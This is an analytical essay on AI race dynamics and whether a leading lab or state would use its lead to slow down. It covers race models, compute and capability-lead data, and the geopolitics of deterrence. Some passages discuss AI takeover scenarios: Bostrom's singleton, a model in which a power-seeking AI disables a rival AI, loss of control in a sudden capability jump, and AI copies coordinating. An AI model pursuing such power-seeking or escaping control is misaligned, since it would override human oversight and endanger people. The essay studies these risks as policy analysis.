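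The argument applies when the danger itself restrains developers. It gives a leader little reason to withhold a tool that shows how dangerous a system is, because a rival that learns its system is riskier than it thought may decide not to release it.

### Developers that respond to each other

In the basic model each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down and see whether its rivals follow. Several models from 2026 drop that restriction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), comes closest to describing a company that uses its lead to take more time.

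Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and can change speed or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, the two companies share a risk of disaster, which can grow as it moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

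In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing" strategy, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

For example, suppose the leader is four months of development above the threshold, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The leader needs to pause for eight months (4 / 0.5). If it is ten months ahead of its rival, safety catches up with two months of the lead left. If it is only six months ahead, the rival draws level while safety is still one month of development short. The two companies then have to decide whether to wait out the last two months together.

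So a lead is long enough for a full pause when it is at least the distance above the threshold divided by the speed of safety progress. Faster safety research shortens the lead needed.

Whether the companies pace depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing by tied companies is not. When it is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so two similar pairs of companies might behave differently depending on what each company expects of the other. Companies that fear losing everything may hold back even when they are tied.

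These results also show that risk compensation depends on how safety improves. Making AI less dangerous above the safety threshold favours racing, because the companies have less to fear, whereas raising the threshold faster favours pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency helps in their model because companies can react to what they see. *Racing to the Precipice* reached a different conclusion about secrecy because companies in its 2013 model couldn't react this way, so a company that learned its rival was close could only use that information to cut corners.

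Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is the better guide to whether a dominant company would be careful. In its model, two companies advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Developing further raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end those profits. The danger from development disappears once both companies have stopped. When the companies see each other's decisions immediately, competition always takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

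That supports dominance, but a monopolist still accepts some risk. It keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. Suppose that each further year of development raises a monopolist's profit by 12% at first, and that this rate falls by two percentage points a year. The annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one point a year. The monopolist stops after four years, when both rates are 4%, having run a total risk of about 8%. If competition pushed the stopping point to five years, the total risk would be about 12%. In this example, removing the competitor would eliminate only about a third of the risk.

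In some versions of the model, competition doesn't affect how far the technology advances. This happens when a rival's progress lowers a company's profits but doesn't change the percentage by which those profits would grow if the company advanced further. A wide lead would then not make the company more cautious.

Disaster is more likely when companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it ever would. In the model, if monitoring is very poor or trust is low enough, both may race forever, and disaster is certain. A dominant company would have less need for trust or monitoring, which may be a stronger argument for dominance than the claim that a monopolist would be naturally cautious.

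*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. A wide lead mostly eases the contest. It wouldn't make an impatient leader patient, or give it much reason to count harm to people who aren't its customers or shareholders. The paper also notes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues on the number of teams.

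*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar approach to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A larger capability gap makes the leader more likely to win if both choose the same course, but each state's willingness to pause also depends on how much the winner gains, how harmful an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain the technology is. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

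### How much of a lead would precautions use up?

The models take how much a developer loses by being cautious as an input. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates this loss for American safety rules. It puts the American advantage in total computing power at ten to one, which it equates to a lead of one to two years.

The post examined rules including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly required large AI companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It estimated that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training a model like the then-unreleased GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI laboratories told its author that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs.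 Outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips might add another 1%.

On that estimate, safety rules would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If lead time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, the developer would lose roughly three to six days of a one- to two-year lead. Even if the rules used 10% of training compute, the loss would be only two to four weeks. A six-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of that lead.

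The 1% figure is informal, and delay can matter more than money if a test holds up a release at a bad moment. A national average also hides differences between individual companies' positions. A three-day delay is trivial for a company whose Chinese rival is a year behind, but it might matter to one racing a domestic competitor to launch the same product. Rules that bind both companies largely solve that problem.

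Astral Codex Ten adds that some safety rules could extend the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they secure their unreleased model weights, and better security makes the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Chip exports could affect the lead far more than safety rules. The post cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one.

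The cost estimate weakens the common excuse that competition forces developers to be careless. A developer that skips a test that costs 1% as much as training can't plausibly blame a rival that is months behind. A large lead matters mainly for expensive precautions, such as long pauses or shifting much of a company's computing power to safety research.

### What leaders have done with their leads

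In at least one historical case, the leader didn't slow down after its main technological competitor dropped out. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war. The United States was still at war with Japan, however, so it had other reasons to hurry.

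AI executives say that competition keeps them from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These statements committed them to little, because the condition for a pause had not been met.

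Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 adopted a version of the lead-as-time argument by making pausing depend on whether the company had a significant lead. This follows the logic of the basic race model, in which a leader with a close rival gains little by being careful. It also means the company promised the least restraint in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, while rivals were close, so some kinds of pause don't require a wide lead. These pauses fit the 2013 model less well than Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which tied companies may stop if they think the danger is high enough.

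These cases are weaker evidence that a company without a lead would accept a long delay. Pausing some training disrupts a company much less than stopping all of it, because researchers can carry on with other work. The two companies also held back during the same few months, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. And a company that doubts it can control its own systems has reasons to stop that have little to do with its position in the race, including the damage an accident could do to its business.

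## Is anyone dominant in frontier AI, and could dominance last?

Hegemonic stability theory applies only if one country or company is dominant. Krasner could check this for Britain with figures on trade and income, but AI has no agreed measure of power. One company may have the best model while others own most of the computing power, and a country may be well ahead even though its leading companies are nearly level.

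### How long companies stay in front

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, and 16 more models had held first place by June 2026. These 17 models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, for 98 days.

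Companies hold the lead for longer than single models do, because they often beat their own leading model with a new one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, which extended the company's lead to 194 consecutive days. OpenAI also led on Epoch's scores from December 2025 until at least June 2026, through a series of models.

That second lead was very small. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that scored 155.85 and 155.55. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. A later version of Epoch's table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again by 0.29 points, but the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide, so a company in this position can't really know whether it is leading.

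By September, Anthropic led a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), with OpenAI second and Meta third. Anthropic was still first in late November.

Revenue is more concentrated. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But there are still two companies at the top, and they compete for the same customers.

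Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of these five companies sell computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, and some also build rival models. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, so the five companies' control of computing power could become a weaker check on them.

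### The American lead in chips and in models

The United States is much closer to dominance than any company is. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about seven to one compares with Britain's two to one in trade and investment in the late nineteenth century.

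China's share of AI computing power is uncertain because of chip smuggling. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into China. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

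The United States has seven times China's computing power, and its models are several months ahead. Estimates of that lead vary. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's widely reported 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March.

Other estimates from 2026 compare a Chinese model with the American models that came before it:

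- In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
- In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. (The institute measured cyber tasks only.)
- In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a gap of three to six months in September could be growing to as much as nine.

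Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their lag also shows how soon a capability becomes available to people whom no company supervises. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The 2.7% and the eight months are less contradictory than they look, because a small difference in scores can represent many months or very few, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch's index in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November, so on this measure Alibaba was six months behind Google. Yet Alibaba's score was only about 5% below the top one.

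Epoch AI finds that the best score among frontier models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, the gap created by a six-month lag grew from about 4 points to about 7.5. China could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still face a larger gap in what the models can do.

Positions in the rankings can also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap comes from a change in the tests. Tom's Hardware attributes the rest partly to new American limits on renting chips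 to Chinese firms in other Asian countries.

None of these estimates comes near the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead, even by the longer estimates. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

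The lead also belongs more to American companies than to the American state. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI was over $109 billion in 2024. He also writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using the company's model in operations in Iran. The government could punish Anthropic but apparently found its model hard to do without. The government can also overrule such companies. Kahn recounts that in June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

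### What the United States buys from abroad

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips but don't manufacture them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Taiwan produces 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.

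A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten the chip supply that the American lead depends on. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that the main effect would be the loss of Taiwanese chips for everyone, while China's own chip production would suffer less. This would narrow the American advantage in new chips, though Huawei makes so few that the change would take years to matter much. The United States would also keep the chips it already had.

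China is more vulnerable in a different way. Epoch calculates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to shocks in semiconductor supply, because so much of what China makes contains chips. Such a shock would badly hurt both countries, so lower exposure is little help to a state that hopes to stabilise the system by itself. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that the usual focus on chips, models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it is, and that the comparison looks less one-sided once it includes raw materials, energy, communications networks and the devices people use.

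### How a narrow lead might become permanent

So far, leads in frontier AI have been modest and have kept changing hands. The case for expecting a larger and more lasting lead rests on the possibility that AI will soon do much of the work of building better AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to give its holder complete world domination. The holder could then set up a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government.

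In Bostrom's account, whether one project gets that far ahead depends on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with how far behind the other projects are. If the transition takes a week and the second project is six months behind, the first will have the only superintelligence for months. If it takes thirty years, several projects will probably go through it together.

A singleton is also much more powerful than a hegemon in Kindleberger's sense, which needs other countries to trade with it and accept its money. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could act without anyone else's consent, so the theory's fourth condition, that others accept the leader, would no longer matter.

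Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more cautious argument in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and chip export controls. If China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He wasn't sure this lead would last, but thought it might because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

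The leader doesn't have to get further ahead in time to become dominant. Suppose a country is six months behind while the frontier advances 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a gap of 7.5 points. If automated research made progress ten times as fast for both countries, the follower could remain six months behind, but the gap would be 75 points. That is more than twice the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Pro. A lead that is only useful today could then be overwhelming for as long as the fast progress continued.

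Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, have modelled what might happen next if the systems themselves seek power. In their model, the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before the second can defend itself. It succeeds whenever

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes eight weeks to prepare and a defence takes four, the result depends on the lag as follows:

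| Lag | Lag plus defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | The second AI defends itself in time |
| 7 weeks | 11 weeks | The first AI wins outright |
| 6 months | 30 weeks | The first AI wins outright |

The middle row uses the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch's index. With these invented attack and defence times, even a lead of that length would be decisive.

The length of the transition to powerful AI, which is central for Bostrom, doesn't affect the result in this model, because both AIs take equally long over it. A slow transition could still help the second AI if its developers used the time to reduce its lag. The model also assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, that a finished defence always works, and that the two can't strike a deal. Real rivals have had strong reasons to bargain even when one of them had the only atomic bombs.

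### The Baker claim and "escape velocity"

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Baker hadn't heard the remark himself. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense."

Amodei answered Baker at length on X, but the investor David Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't directly addressed the alleged remark. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing power to build and run. He called this very different from saying that only one company, or a few, would exist. The remark remains an unconfirmed second-hand claim, and it wouldn't be evidence about the future even if Amodei had made it.

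*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post prompted by the dispute, argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if it gains power faster than others can notice the threat, unite and push back. This argument doesn't depend on who said what in the dispute. The post uses "escape velocity" for the point at which an actor's power sustains itself. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first but then slowed down, which gave their enemies time to form alliances as unlikely as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

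AI could speed up a dominant company enough for it to keep its lead. A small company can normally beat a giant one by hiring clever people who work quickly, but that advantage disappears if the giant can start up thousands of AI workers in an afternoon. Large organisations also become slow because so many people have to keep each other informed, and AI workers can exchange information much faster.

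A commenter on the post made a stronger argument, that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate unusually well because they share the same goals or at least have good grounds to trust one another. The company with the most copies would then gain an advantage that its rivals couldn't reproduce by cooperating. Speed alone wouldn't give it that advantage, since AIs from different companies could also work together quickly, and a coalition of smaller companies might match the largest one. Another commenter noted that better methods of making AI follow human intentions would strengthen the coordination advantage, so progress on safety could make a hegemon more likely.

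The post proposes revenue growth as one way to tell whether a company is approaching escape velocity. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or about 39% a month. From May to August it rose to a reported $65 billion. That is 38% over two or three months, about what the company had been gaining every month earlier in the year. Anthropic was still growing very fast by ordinary standards, but it was slowing down at the stage where the theory requires it to keep up its pace.

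According to the post, other companies and governments had also begun to push back against Anthropic. It interprets Meta's price cuts, a joint stand by large AI companies in favour of open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government as early attempts to contain Anthropic. Each also has an ordinary commercial or political explanation. The post's judgement that Anthropic's opponents were still stronger when combined seems right, given how much of the computing hardware they own.

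### How followers keep up

A follower in AI can learn a great deal from the leader's products, whereas a country without a nuclear bomb couldn't learn this way from another country's. The main method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

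Distillation narrows a gap without closing it, since the student model learns from one that is already ahead. It also works only on models the leader lets people use. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, which was the most useful part to copy. A company could go further and keep its best system for its own researchers. Rivals then couldn't distil that system, though they could still steal its weights. This is the situation Amodei's argument describes, where the leader gains most from using its AI to build the next one.

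Followers also benefit from cheaper methods. According to Stanford HAI, the small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A leader that spends billions to reach a new level of performance often shows others that it is possible, and they then find cheaper ways to reach it.

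There are also many rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An American company that outpaced DeepSeek would still face Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. But if progress comes to depend mostly on enormous numbers of chips, many small competitors may be less of a threat than one large one.

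### Is AI research speeding itself up?

At the present pace of progress, distillation and cheaper methods keep followers within months of the leader. They may no longer do so if AI research starts to accelerate itself, so the case for sudden dominance depends heavily on whether this acceleration has begun.

The pace of AI progress nearly doubled after April 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The timing suggests that people found a better method, and is little evidence that AI has begun to invent such methods itself.

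Progress on Epoch's scores did not keep speeding up, at least up to the spring of 2026, as it should have if AI systems were already accelerating research strongly. The best model's score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 161.3 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 16 points a year. AI may still have contributed a lot, because each new advance could be harder to find than the last, and researchers might have slowed down without its help. Models from the second half of 2026 could also change the trend.

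A more direct test is to give AI agents a research problem and see what they produce. In their newsletter, Harry and Anthony describe an experiment in which Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did the engineering very well, but the graders rejected both papers the agents wrote. One agent stopped exploring after five of its 36 hours. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better, but for now the agents seem better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth trying.

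A shortage of computing power may slow even an excellent automated researcher, because it needs chips to run its experiments. Epoch points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they use most of those chips, they can grow only as fast as the world builds more, and companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

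### Does the theory's first condition hold?

No company meets the condition of lasting dominance. Since GPT-4, no company has led Epoch's index for more than about half a year, and the leads have often been too small to measure.

The United States partly meets the standard for dominance. Its lead in AI computing power is larger than Britain's lead in trade ever was, and it has lasted for several years. But a rival whose models are six to nine months behind can still compete, and American companies can't make their best chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands.

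A coalition of the United States and its main chip suppliers would be a much better candidate for dominance. Together, its members could control access to nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. But they would have to act together, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments weigh their own interests when deciding whom their companies can sell to.

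## Would the attempt to become dominant make the race worse?

Hegemonic stability theory compares a world that has a leader with one that doesn't. It focuses much less on how the leader becomes dominant, which matters for AI because nobody is fully dominant yet. The United States is the closest, and it would have to widen its lead over a nuclear-armed rival whose models are less than a year behind.

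Political scientists have two ideas about that kind of transition. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, holds that a major war is least likely when one state is clearly the strongest and most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it. Nearly all the cases scholars have used to test the theory are European and date from after 1820, so it may not apply everywhere. The security dilemma is that what one state does to protect itself can make another less safe. The other state responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight.

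Power transition theory suggests that a country slightly ahead should keep its challenger from catching up, but the security dilemma suggests that the challenger will treat the attempt as a threat.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They don't try to show that superintelligence is near, or how likely it is to escape control. Instead they start from two assumptions that people like Aschenbrenner need in order to justify racing:

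- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
- States understand this, act rationally, and care most about their own survival.

Advocates of racing conclude from these assumptions that the United States must win the race, but Katzke and Futerman think the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman start with the danger of war. If China's leaders accept both assumptions, an American superintelligence project threatens their country's survival, and they have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. They might expect a cyberattack or conventional strike to stay limited because the United States wouldn't want a nuclear war either. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. American advocates have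 also given China cause for alarm. Amodei wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to gain military superiority and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its project, but it would struggle to conceal the construction and the electricity use. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country had time to spare for safety. Better security gives a rival more reason to attack, because it can no longer steal American research.

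The next danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. A sudden jump also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on the new one. A state that lost control of an AI able to defeat any army would be in as much danger as if its rival had won.

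Even if the United States won the race as planned, the few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over their own country as their country had over others. The United States could then lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

The argument about an unaware China is the weakest part of the case. A country can race against a rival that hasn't started yet. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of advanced AI eventually, which is why he valued a head start. A crash programme might well make the party recognise it sooner. But American companies are mostly improving commercial products step by step, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

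Their first assumption could also be false. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI couldn't reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. The attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to race or to attack. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear could be enough to start a war.

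### How much trust would restraint take?

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Many people assume instead that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs, using Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
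|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors would only have to be good enough to give each side reasonable confidence in the other.

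This conclusion depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone:

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the other's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

Katzke and Futerman set the value at 2 because they think even the winner would probably suffer war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. Aschenbrenner would presumably put it above 10, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Trust wouldn't be enough then, and each side would need a way to catch the other cheating in time to stop it.

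### Deterrence by sabotage

If a bid for dominance gives rivals a reason to attack, the threat of attack might prevent the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control, since either outcome would threaten them.

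Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

They think this already describes the position of the great powers, because data centres are so hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. To reduce the risk of war, they want governments to agree on what each kind of action would mean, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to tell a superintelligence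 project from an ordinary chatbot service.

This would be a system for stability without a hegemon, because each great power could restrain the others by threatening sabotage.

But deterrence only works if everyone knows what will trigger a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence would need clear limits that rivals can monitor, and states able and willing to act. It adds that AI projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but that foreign governments can still get past. That would be hard to maintain, since a company that fixes a flaw to stop criminals may also lock out a foreign intelligence agency.

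Training runs are unpredictable, so secret sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, but a government that doesn't know it was sabotaged won't learn to hold back, and one whose training run fails by accident may blame a rival. Mueller adds that covert attacks weaken threats of retaliation, because the victim has to know whom to punish.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that if developers learn to resist sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that a government would carry out such a threat. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival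 from doing something that looks harmless. They think either country might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, but by then there might be very little time to act.

Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a project than to deter a determined government from starting one. A delay could still be valuable if the rivals used it to negotiate, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

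### Would a dominant state have to rely on force?

Some critics of Aschenbrenner and Amodei think that seeking hegemony through AI would raise the chance of catastrophe even if superintelligence weren't militarily decisive. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The bigger the lead a state seeks, the harder its rivals work against it.
2. Even a hegemon can't make other countries follow its AI policy.
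3. Seeking dominance damages the alliances, trade and institutions it could otherwise use to influence them, so it comes to rely on military threats.
4. Relying on military threats would bring back the near misses of the Cold War, with dangerous AI added.

Support for the first step is mixed. Critics cite power transition theory in its favour, but Organski expected peace when one state was far ahead. Rivals also did not band together against the United States for many years after the Cold War. The step is more convincing for a country that is still trying to pull ahead, since its rivals can hope to stop it.

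The second step has better evidence. In the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it couldn't persuade India and Pakistan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or prevent their nuclear tests in 1998. Someone who expects superintelligence to be overwhelming would reply that the United States had nothing comparable then.

The third step is the weakest. A country with the best AI would have more to offer its allies, including chips and access to its models. It would be left with only threats if it refused to share these, or used them to bully its allies so often that they looked for other suppliers. Either is possible, but a dominant country could choose to avoid both.

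Neither American superiority nor parity with the Soviet Union prevented nuclear near misses. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, opposed using a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. In 1983, when the two sides were roughly level, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

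Critics also point out that small risks add up over time. If each year's risk is independent, a 1% annual chance of catastrophe becomes a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is an argument against any long standoff, whether or not the rivals are evenly matched.

### The case for seeking dominance anyway

Supporters of American dominance can reply that the race already exists, so American restraint would only help China. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

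These are signs of serious competition, but they don't show that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear evidence that it is in what the Chinese government says or does in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the actual race to human-level AI as mainly between American companies. The American government could slow those companies without China's agreement, though it would have to accept a smaller lead.

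Supporters can also argue that a wide lead would persuade challengers to give up. That is consistent with power transition theory and with the race model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard with no hope of catching up waits. But the political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2023 that rising powers have often lashed out when they realised they wouldn't catch up. Even if he is wrong, the United States would first have to build that lead while China could still respond.

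Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long stretch of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. Faster and more open development could shorten that period and reduce the guessing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks speed is itself the problem because it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a country seeking a monopoly has good reason to avoid.

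The best reason to seek dominance is that coming second to an authoritarian power could be worse than the risks of racing. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy. They imagine an American government that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. That government would build superintelligence if it considered the two outcomes equally bad.

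Extinction is probably worse than domination, though. Suppose it is three times as bad, and that a Chinese project would carry the same 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm from building is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. The expected harm from holding back is 0.20 × (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 3) = 0.24, so under these assumptions the government should hold back.

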